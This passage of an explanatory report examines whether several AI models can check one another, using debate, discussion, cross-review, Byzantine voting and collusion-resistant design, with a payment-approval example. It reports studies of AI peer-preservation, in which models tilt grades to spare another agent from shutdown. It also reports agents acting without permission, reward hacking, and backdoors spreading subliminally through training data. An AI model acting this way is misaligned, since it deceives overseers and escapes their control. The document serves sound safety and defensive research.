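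Irving and colleagues support the claim with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, which roughly means its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. On its own, the program can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also solve those in the class NP. If two perfect players debate in front of it for a polynomial number of turns, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

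Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit, such as 2³⁰⁰. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on, until about 300 splits leave a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that number is prime, so Alice cannot win with a false total.

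Irving and colleagues present these arguments only as analogies. The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge that never makes a mistake. It also assumes that Bob can find the false half, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how this can fail. A dishonest debater may be able to split a question into parts so that exactly one part is false, but neither debater can feasibly work out which. The paper proposes that the second debater estimate how likely each part is to be right instead of solving it.

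#### Do judges get better answers?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve.

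The percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The 95% interval around the second figure runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make people reliable judges. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. An earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people gained from a debate (6.9 points) but not from a single adviser.

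Results with AI judges were mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges were correct 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. These findings are compatible because a model can be more accurate than a person without having learned anything from the debate.

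Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a firm can test for both conditions before it builds a debate system.

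Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. This made no measurable difference. One written objection may therefore be as useful to the payment firm's clerk as a long exchange, and it is quicker to read.

Debate may still be valuable in training, which was its original purpose. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on feedback from an AI model. They also cite an experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker judge learned to exploit that judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges, and concluded that cognitive biases do compromise debate.

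### Discussion until agreement

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularised debate between AI agents. Three copies of a ChatGPT model each answered a question, read the others' answers and updated their own. On arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and debate 82%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Sometimes all the copies started out wrong and still reached the right answer.

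This comparison favoured discussion, because each agent answered more than once. A fair test gives the vote as many answers as the discussion. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran this test with 23 small open models. They compared three agents discussing each question for three rounds with a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. On average across four tasks, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, the discussion 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the vote, because the agents had to reread one another's answers.

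Even when teams combined three different models, discussion scored about one percentage point lower than a vote over nine answers from the same models. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long discussions sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model could take in, a problem that could distort other studies. Fixing it eliminated an apparent 1.8-point disadvantage for discussion.

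*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with several forms of discussion on seven benchmarks. With five copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of discussion averaged 73.8%. This difference came entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. With a Llama model, however, voting led by about two points even on those six.

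#### Why talking can spread a mistake

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that resembles drawing marbles from an urn. Suppose each agent has an urn with six marbles for the right answer and four for the wrong one. It answers by drawing a marble and putting it back. After hearing the other agents' answers, it adds a matching marble for each. If the others are also right 60% of the time, on average 60% of the added marbles are right, so the expected share of right marbles stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Chance in the first round can still pull a group towards or away from the right answer, but these shifts cancel out on average.

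The agents in this model count answers without judging the reasons for them, so the theorem mostly restates that assumption. The measurements are better evidence. Choi and colleagues found that agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents that gave in to their peers went from wrong to right 349 times and from right to wrong 295 times. In another of the study's tests, GPT-4o was right 14% of the time when one of its four peers had the right answer, and 89% when three did.

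*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one of three agents a misleading passage before they discussed ethical questions. During the discussion, the share of agents given the passage that chose the planted wrong answer fell from 53–64% to 31–47%, depending on the setting, while the share among the other agents rose from 16% to 26–31%. Taking the middle of each range, the planted answer made up about 30% of all answers before the discussion and 32% after it, so the discussion mostly moved the mistake from one agent to the others.

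Even if accuracy stays the same, discussion can destroy a useful warning. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three agents answer medical exam questions separately, read a summary of all three analyses and vote again. These are the results for the model Qwen3-32B on questions from the US medical licensing exam:

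| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents agree | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| Questions on which all three agree on a wrong answer | 8.2% | 15.0% |

A lone dissenter adopted the majority's answer 76% of the time when the dissenter was wrong, but also 72% of the time when it was right, so agreement after the discussion was weak evidence of whether an answer was correct. Suppose a hospital refers the least certain fifth of the questions to a doctor. If it chooses them by the first votes, 10.2% of the remaining answers are wrong, compared with 15.5% if it uses the votes after discussion. The second figure is hardly better than the 16.7% error rate with no referrals. On a set of Vietnamese questions, discussion also made disagreement a weaker warning of error when the three agents were different models.

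Confidence scores are unlikely to reveal when a model has abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models that made this switch gave the wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a small correct minority can win over a group. Let c be the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer as its own. Let γ measure how much more often agents that see dissent move to the right answer than away from it. In each round, the correct minority is multiplied by:

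1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which requires c to be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority grows only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. Mansuri and colleagues measured hidden disagreement by also asking each agent for its answer privately. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement and made discussion more useful. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also helped, because reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more readily. If γ is zero, telling agents to speak up won't help, because agents that hear dissent are no more likely to move towards the truth than away from it.

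The payment example shows what this could cost. Take the earlier 10 million payments, of which 10,000 are bad, and suppose that the firm lets its models discuss each payment before applying a single veto. Assume that a lone dissenter gives in 70% of the time when it is right and 76% when it is wrong, roughly as in the medical study:

| Rule | Bad payments made | Extra good payments checked | Total cost |
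|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on the first verdicts | 13 | 576,000 | $3.14 million |
| Veto after discussion | 40 | 138,000 | $1.49 million |
| Majority of the first verdicts | 51 | 0 | $1.02 million |
| Check if the first probabilities differ by more than 0.7 | 25 | 40,000 | $0.70 million |

Discussion lowers the cost of the veto by removing many false alarms, but it also triples the number of bad payments. The rules in the last two rows cost less and require no discussion between the models.

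### Reviewing finished work

Unlike a voter, a reviewer has to find mistakes that nobody has pointed out. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and then plant five errors in each. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed them. A typical review by Claude in a new session found 27% of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, found 38%.

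Two reviews by different models found more errors than two by the same model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come largely from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

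Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors and found 85. In the runs behind this result, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent, so the two reviewers, like models that vote, missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

These figures are rough. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its results by hand. It used Korean descriptions for the matching, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage because many of its reviews were in English. Claude's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run.

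Starting a new session keeps the reviewer from seeing the conversation that produced the work. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but was not significantly better than a single review there. The result is therefore mainly evidence against having a model review its work a second time in the same session.

#### Do models favour their own work?

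*CoEval* (2026), which presents a method for ranking language models, cites studies in which model judges gave higher scores to output from the same model or model family. It therefore bars judges from scoring models made by their own vendor. This prevents favouritism towards a vendor's own models, but not mistakes that models from different vendors share.

When the task is to find errors rather than give scores, a reviewer from the same model family may even have an advantage. In Song's experiment, Claude did better than every outside reviewer on code, after accounting for false alarms, but worse than all of them on tutorials. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, but they are a good reason for a firm to compare reviewers on its own kind of work instead of assuming that an outsider is always best.

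#### Giving the reviewer something to check against

Reviewers also raise false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' false alarms to the reviewer's training, and in 136 of those the reviewer said a real feature or tool did not exist. Checking the documentation would probably have settled most of these cases, but asking another model might not have, because one with equally old training data could make the same mistake.

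Running a test is better still, if the work allows it. In the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used, a critic could name an input on which the program would fail. Anyone can then run the program on that input, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the critic is. A proof checker can similarly verify a mathematical proof, which lets a human or AI reviewer concentrate on whether the proved statement is the one the user needed.

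A reviewing agent that has tools can still do an incomplete review by running only the tests that pass. It should therefore have to report what it checked and what it found, so that someone else can repeat the check.

### What the second payment model should see

The second model needs enough information to find a mistake, but nothing that reveals what others have concluded:

| Information | Show it? | Reason |
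|---|---|---|
| The invoice, the original order and the proposed transfer | Yes | Many bad payments look wrong only when compared with the order |
| The supplier's verified account number and payment history | Yes | Code should fetch these directly, so that the paying agent cannot misreport them |
| The paying agent's explanation | No | A persuasive explanation can mislead the reviewer |
| The first model's verdict and confidence | No | The second model may simply adopt them |
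| The name of the model that prepared the payment | No | The reviewer may favour its own family |
| The number of approvals so far | No | It puts pressure on a dissenter to agree |

Hiding the paying agent's explanation may also hide a useful fact, such as a call in which the supplier changed its account number. The firm should pass on the record of the call instead of the agent's description of it. Caution is warranted because, in an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger AI advisers, each arguing for one answer, won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate.

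Removing the first model's name from its verdict is not enough to prevent the reviewer from conforming to it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* suggests that models often switch to an answer that appears in their input even if it is not attributed to anyone. The writing style may also reveal the author, which is another reason to choose a reviewer from a different model family.

The evidence is less clear on whether to hide the original request. In Song's experiment, hiding it seemed to help the two weaker outside reviewers slightly and made almost no difference to the strongest, but Song did not test these effects for significance. For payments, the order should stay visible, because only comparing the invoice with the order would reveal that the firm ordered 10 laptops and is paying for 100.

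The firm should save each model's verdict and reasons before any model sees another's. If all three approve, discussion would add little. In the medical study, skipping discussion whenever the first votes were unanimous changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points and cut model calls per question from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

If the verdicts are split and the case goes to the clerk, the model that blocked the payment should state one objection that someone can check, such as "this account number differs from the one on the last six invoices". Code can compare the numbers, and the clerk can telephone the supplier if they differ. The other models may respond to the objection, but their responses should not cancel the block. The clerk should see both the responses and the original verdicts. The firm should record how each dispute ended. After a few hundred cases, it will know how often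 each model's lone objections were right and can adjust its threshold for sending payments to the clerk.

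## Planning for members that may deceive or collude

The payment models discussed so far made mistakes only by accident. A deceptive model, unlike a worn-out memory chip, might choose the most damaging moment to fail. It could judge every test payment correctly, then approve one large transfer to a thief, and other models could approve it too. A model might acquire such aims by accident during training, or an attacker might plant them.

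Test results are then a much weaker guide. Error correlation and the co-failure rate describe how the models judged past payments, so they give little information about a payment that an attacker has arranged for some of the models to approve.

Take the earlier example with skilful forgeries, and suppose that hostile models approve every bad payment while the honest ones err as before:

| Hostile models | Bad payments approved by two out of three | Bad payments approved by all three (single veto) |
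|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51% | 0.13% |
| One | 1.7% | 0.26% |
| Two | 100% | 1% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

With one hostile model, the majority vote does worse than a single honest model, which approves 1% of bad payments, because a mistake by either honest model is enough for a bad payment to pass. The veto works much better, but a hostile model could use it to block every payment. Byzantine agreement among 3f + 1 members tolerates at most f hostile ones, and consensus sampling needs enough safe models to outweigh the rest. The designer therefore has to judge how many members could turn hostile together.

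### The Godzilla argument

Some researchers doubt that people should ever rely on one AI to guard against another. *Godzilla Strategies* (Wentworth, 2022) takes a comparison from a comic essay by James Mickens, who wrote that correcting faulty hardware with software is like "asking Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan". Wentworth applies it to having one AI oversee another, having two AIs debate, and using a partly trustworthy AI to help build its successor.

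Wentworth's argument is mainly about recovery. People use an AI overseer because they cannot notice the relevant problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, nobody else will catch it. He is very confident that something unforeseen will go wrong, so he expects any plan that cannot survive one surprise to fail. He thinks fixing every known weakness gives false confidence because the unknown ones remain.

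The argument is strongest where failures stay hidden. The payment firm would usually discover a theft, because the real supplier would complain about not being paid. But if one AI writes a million lines of code and another reviews them, the firm may never learn that both left a security hole. Before relying on an AI checker, a designer should work out how anyone would discover that it had failed, and whether they would do so in time.

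#### Replies to the argument

One reader of Wentworth's post replied that many imperfect safeguards add up, and that a new one helps if it catches some failures the others miss. The reader would let a weaker AI do nothing except send a signal that shuts the stronger AI down. If the weaker AI misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it, apart from the cost and the risk that they become careless. Wentworth answered that this holds only if the safeguard cannot cause failures itself. Some safeguards can, as the monitor that blanked the displays on American Airlines Flight 903 did. He also expected AI-based detectors to fail together, because a change in how the overseen AI reasons could defeat all of them at once.

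Another reader pointed out that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Servers correct flipped bits in their memory, data centres keep running while disks fail, and a simple "watchdog" restarts a frozen processor. In reply to a similar point, Wentworth said that error correction rests on a well-tested theory and that no comparable theory exists for AI.

A third participant said the engineering examples may not carry over because they mostly assume that failures are random and independent. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, reveals accidental damage, but detecting deliberate changes requires a cryptographic signature. Guarding against deceptive AI is therefore closer to computer security than to reliability engineering. This seems right, but it does not make the task hopeless, because, as another reader noted, partial successes count in security too.

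Readers also defended weaker checkers. An older AI may be less capable than its successor but more trustworthy, so it could pass checks that the successor fails. One reader proposed a chain that starts with a human, in which each member oversees an AI slightly stronger than itself. A trustworthy AI in the chain could also report that it doesn't know how to make the next one safe. Wentworth objected that a hundred links only add more places for something to go wrong. The reader answered that several interlinked chains could survive a broken link.

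The benefit of a second checker depends on how often both checkers fail together. If each of 100 links holds with probability 99% and any break is fatal, the chain holds only 37% of the time. With two independent checkers at each link, each 99% reliable and either one sufficient, the chain holds 99% of the time. But if half of each checker's failures coincide with the other's, the figure drops to 61%.

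Wentworth narrowed his claim during the discussion. He mainly objects to plans whose primary protection is one AI saving people from another. His objection does not cover AI research assistants, because a human stays involved. It therefore does not rule out the kind of help that a critic described to him in *Utilizing AI for alignment*, such as a search engine that uses a language model. He also accepts that AI overseers could be part of a plan that solves the hard part of the problem some other way, though he thinks they would add little and might make the system more fragile. The payment firm's design fits this narrower claim if the verified account list and the clerk provide the main protection and the three models are an extra layer.

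### Dividing the work among competing systems

Another reply was that people benefit when powerful parties compete for their approval, as voters do when politicians face rivals. Wentworth doubted that AIs much more capable than people would need their approval. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, avoids relying on such bargaining by never giving one system the whole job. He divides a large task into four roles:

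- **Proposing:** AI models compete to produce plans and criticise them.
- **Choosing:** people decide, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems.
- **Executing:** specialised agents carry out small steps within a budget and a schedule.
- **Overseeing:** other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

In the payment firm, one model could draft the week's payments and two others could look for errors. The clerk would approve the list, a simple program would send only the approved transfers, and a separate system would compare the bank statement with the list. No model could both add a payment and release it. Firms often divide duties among employees to prevent one person from doing both.

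Dividing the work doesn't help if the systems collude. Drexler argues that collusion is not inevitable, because it depends on conditions that designers can control:

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | For the payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Few | Many | Three is a small number |
| Effect of one honest member | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Two models can defeat a majority vote; a veto takes all three |
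| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposing goals | Use different base models and reward one for finding errors |
| Communication | Any member can reach any other | Few, limited channels | Models cannot send one another messages |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little visible | Models keep no memory from one payment to the next |
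| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows these circumstances | Members lack this knowledge | Models do not learn which others are voting |

The second row probably matters most when members are few. Suppose each of five critics would independently join a scheme with probability 50%. A scheme that needs all five succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that needs only three succeeds 50% of the time. Adding critics therefore helps much more if each one can stop the scheme.

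Drexler supports these conditions with reasoning from game theory, not experiments. He first set them out for systems that only answer questions and whose inputs the designer controls. Agents with memory, tools and internet access meet fewer of the conditions. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents had built themselves a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

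Limiting communication may also not be enough. One participant in the Godzilla discussion warned that AIs could coordinate without exchanging messages. This is easiest to imagine with copies of one model, which would respond to a situation in much the same way. Diversity should make such coordination harder, but the overlap Kohli measured between different companies' models suggests that diversity is difficult to get.

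### When AIs have to police one another

*"Redundant" AI alignment* models a more extreme case. Several superhuman AIs serve different people, and if one goes out of control, the others try to shut it down. Each AI has a capability x, drawn at random from the same distribution, and tries to go out of control with probability p(x). The others stop it if their combined strength, C, is greater than x, and a catastrophe happens if they fail.

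The result depends on how C combines their capabilities. If the AIs cannot cooperate, C is the capability of the strongest other AI. Only the most capable AI can then escape, because every other AI faces a more capable one. If they cooperate perfectly, C is the sum of their capabilities, and the most capable AI escapes only if it is at least as capable as all the others combined.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let capability be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let p(x) = 0.1x, so that stronger AIs defect more often. A single AI has an average capability of 0.5, so the risk is 5%. The strongest of n AIs has an average capability of n/(n + 1). Without cooperation, the risk is therefore:

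0.1 × n/(n + 1)

For three AIs, the risk is 7.5%. With perfect cooperation, the strongest of the three exceeds the other two combined half the time, which halves the risk to 3.75%. In general, for n AIs, the strongest exceeds the rest combined with probability 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1.

| Number of AIs | Risk if only the strongest opponent counts | Risk if the opponents' strengths add up |
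|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.35% |

In the middle column, adding AIs is harmful because a larger group is more likely to include one so capable that nobody can stop it. If all AIs were equally likely to defect, adding more would neither help nor harm in that case.

Real cooperation would probably fall between these extremes. The essay multiplies the combined strength of M cooperating AIs by M⁻ᶜ, where c reflects how much strength they lose by working together, and then by a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. If an AI with capability 0.9 defects and the other two have 0.6 and 0.5, their sum of 1.1 is enough to stop it. With c = 0.5, their combined strength falls to 0.78 and the defector escapes. It also escapes if they lose no strength by working together but a = 0.8, because their strength is then 0.88.

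The essay also includes a simulation that allows for uncertainty about all these values, with an average defection probability of 5%. With ten AIs, the risk of catastrophe was at most 15% with 95% confidence, and with 200 it was at most 1%. Under the same assumptions, a single AI's risk is also below 15% with 95% confidence, so the figure for ten AIs does not by itself show a benefit from redundancy. In a later scenario, where the AIs have improved for longer and the gaps between them have grown, risks above 10% were quite likely even with 200 AIs. The essay concludes that redundancy would be useful early on but could quickly lose its effect.

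These results may still be too optimistic because the calculation assumes that the other AIs all oppose the defector. The essay mentions secret cooperation but does not model it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one shared cause makes all five AIs defect at once. The risk then rises from 0.35% to about 1.3%, and adding more AIs with the same weakness cannot bring it below 1%.

The payment firm's voter counts each model's verdict equally, so a more capable model should have little advantage over the others. This works only if no model can move money without the voter's approval, so only the program that sends approved transfers should have the bank credentials.

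### Do models protect one another?

Models may also be lenient towards one another without agreeing to collude. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes resisted the shutdown of other AI agents. In one test, a model graded another agent's work, knowing that a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and also found that models tilted their evaluations in the other agent's favour, more so if the two had worked well together before.

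When the researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models they tested protected the human about as much, so the models did not seem to be showing loyalty to AI in particular. Within one family of models, smaller ones generally protected their peers more, although the trend was uneven. The size of the effect is uncertain because the replication used small samples, another language model scored some of the results, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points.

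A firm can reduce this risk by not telling the reviewer what will happen to the model that did the work or how well the two models have cooperated. Some models, notably Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the grading task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Unlike an inflated score, which looks like any other score, a refusal is visible, so the firm can pass the case to a person.

### What the members may have in common

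Counting honest votes is useful only if the members do not all become dishonest for the same reason. Suppose each of the three payment models has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least two have one is only 0.03%. If any backdoor would come from an underlying model that all three share, that chance is 1%, and a veto does not help because all three would have the backdoor.

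Backdoors and other traits can also spread through training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on those numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

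Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They had this teacher model generate number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining data still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of comparison models. The effect also appeared when a student learned from the teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems, so checking that training data looks harmless is not enough.

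*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can spread this way. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text. When students saw only the numbers, the backdoor still spread, but it took 50 times as much data.

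In all these cases, the teacher and student started from the same base model, the version before the extra training. It is less clear whether traits spread between different base models. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably have the same starting point, but not between models with different starting points. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

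Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer of preferences between models with different architectures. They ran thousands of experiments with small models and counted how often a student preferred the animal its teacher preferred more strongly than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When their architectures differed, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. A smaller study could easily miss an effect this weak, which may explain the earlier negative results.

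Using different base models for teacher and student gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These experiments mostly tested harmless preferences, so they do not show that a backdoor would spread as easily. But buying models from three companies gives weaker protection if all three trained their models on the same teacher's output.

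Even without any tampering, members can be vulnerable to the same attack, such as a prompt that bypasses many models' safeguards. The payment firm should therefore look for each of these shared weaknesses separately:

| What the models share | How it defeats the vote | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the parameters set in training) | Three products built on one base model inherit its flaws | Ask each vendor which base model it uses, and take only one product per base |
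| Training data | The same source, or the same teacher's output, gives several models one trait | Ask which models generated the training data |
| A planted backdoor | One trigger turns every model that contains it | Keep the account rule in ordinary code, which does not depend on any model |
| Vulnerability to one attack | The same misleading invoice deceives every model that reads it | Include a check that never reads the invoice, such as a call to the supplier's known number |

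## Checking whether a proposed design is new

People who propose that several AI systems should check one another often say that the idea is new. A search for prior art, meaning earlier published work that contains all or part of an idea, has practical value beyond academia and patent law. If engineers have used an arrangement for decades, somebody has probably found out how it fails. A firm that recognises a vendor's "AI consensus engine" as N-version programming can consult Knight and Leveson's results and ask the vendor how often the engine's component systems fail together.

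### Four separate questions

People who propose a design tend to conflate four questions: whether it is new, whether the reasoning behind it is correct, whether it works, and whether it matters. A good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

The co-failure rate does limit voting, but this result is older than language models. The Six Sigma Agent's claim to tolerate a correlation of 0.99 may well be new, but it rests on an algebra mistake. The theorem behind consensus sampling is correct, though two harmless models may overlap so little on long texts that the system almost never answers. Discussion between copies of a model beats a single answer, but this matters much less because a simple vote over the same number of answers does equally well.

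Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A literature search helps establish whether a design is new. Anyone with the right mathematics can check a proof or recalculate a published figure, but only an experiment can show that a design works. Whether the design matters depends on what the firm would otherwise do, such as using its best single model or telephoning the supplier. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Recalculating the Six Sigma Agent's error rate takes about an hour, far less time than a trial.

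### A procedure for finding prior art

A redundant AI design has five elements: its members, the source of their diversity, the rule that combines their outputs, the fallback, and the guarantee its designers offer. Few designs are new in all five, so it helps to search for each one separately. The main obstacle is that engineers, statisticians, political scientists and security researchers have all studied groups whose members may be wrong, but use different names for the same things.

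| Element | In the payment firm's design | Names to search for in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three language models | Channels, replicas, versions, classifiers, jurors |
| Source of diversity | Different vendors, plus a rule in ordinary code | Design diversity, forced diversity, ensemble diversity |
| Combining rule | Two of three must approve; a wide gap between their probabilities triggers a check | Adjudicator, m-out-of-n, quorum, classifier fusion, judgment aggregation |
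| Fallback | Hold the payment and ask a clerk | Safe state, runtime assurance, reject option, selective prediction, learning to defer |
| Guarantee | A measured co-failure rate with its confidence interval | Probability of failure on demand, common-cause failure, oracle accuracy |

The search then goes like this:

1. Describe each element in one plain sentence, without any names that the proposal has invented. A "meta-verification layer" becomes "a model that reviews the other reviews".
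2. Search for each element under the names that at least two other fields use.
3. When something close turns up, follow its references back to older work, and look for later papers that cite it.
4. Search for the whole combination, because five old elements can still make a new design.
5. Write down what remains, in the form "Earlier work has A, B and C; this design adds D". Keep a record of the search terms, the databases and the date.

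An empty search is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 80% of proposed designs have prior art, and that a search finds it 70% of the time when it exists. After one empty search, the probability that the design is new is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%

A second empty search raises this to 74%, but only if the two searches miss papers independently. Two searches that use the same terms will mostly miss the same papers, just as two similar models miss the same forgeries. That is why step 2 uses other fields' names.

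### A table of prior art

A search for earlier versions of a redundant AI design should reach at least the following work:

| Date | Work | What it already contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1785 | Condorcet's jury theorem | Majority voting by independent, competent voters |
| 1952, published 1956 | Von Neumann's majority organ | A reliable machine built from unreliable parts that vote |
| 1962 | Triple modular redundancy | Two-out-of-three voting, with the voter triplicated as well |
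| 1977 | N-version programming | Separately written programs that vote |
| 1982 | Byzantine agreement | Agreement among members when some of them lie |
| 1985 | The Eckhardt and Lee model | An explanation of why separately written programs fail together |
| 1990 | Neural-network ensembles | Several trained networks whose outputs a program combines |
| 1990s | Simplex | A complex controller, a monitor and a simple fallback |
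| 1999 | Practical Byzantine fault tolerance | A leader that proposes, members that confirm, and a way to replace the leader |
| 2018 | AI safety via debate | Two AI systems that attack each other's answers before a judge |
| About 2019 | N-version machine learning | Different machine-learning models that do one safety-critical task and check one another |
| 2025 | deVadoss and Artzt | Byzantine agreement among AI models, including language models |
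| 2025 | Consensus sampling | Releasing only text that enough models could plausibly have written |
| 2026 | The Six Sigma Agent | Five to 13 models that vote on each small step of a job |
| 2026 | Chen | Co-failure rates measured across up to 67 language models |

Nothing in the payment firm's design is new. Two-out-of-three voting dates from 1962, separately developed members from 1977, and a simple checker with a fallback from the 1990s. Accountants required two signatures on large cheques long before language models existed. The firm could still contribute a measurement of how often three current models from different vendors approve the same forged invoice, which the earlier work could not provide.

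### What remains of a "radically new" approach

deVadoss and Artzt use the words "radically new" in their introduction, but they are open about where most of the parts come from. Sorting the design by origin leaves little unaccounted for:

| Part of the design | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 3f + 1 members, with agreement among 2f + 1 | Byzantine fault tolerance, which they cite |
| A leader that proposes an output, and a way to replace it | Castro and Liskov's protocol, which they cite |
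| Modules that different teams design | N-version programming, which they name |
| Networks with different training data or starting points | Deep ensembles, which they cite |
| Computers that vote, with a separate backup | The Space Shuttle, which they cite |
| A supervisor that isolates and restarts a deviating module | Fault containment units, which they cite |

The remaining idea is to treat a language model that has been tricked, or that deceives its users, as a Byzantine node, so that a protocol designed for computers that send false information can contain it. This idea also has close precedents, since robotics researchers had already used Byzantine consensus and work on N-version machine learning had already used different models to check one another. In effect, deVadoss and Artzt propose a known protocol for a new kind of node and work out some practical details, such as reducing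 answers to a common set of options before a vote.

The full phrase is "radically new" *for the industry*, which may only mean that AI companies do not build their products this way. That claim about business practice could be true even if every part of the design were 40 years old, but it would need a survey of companies to support it.

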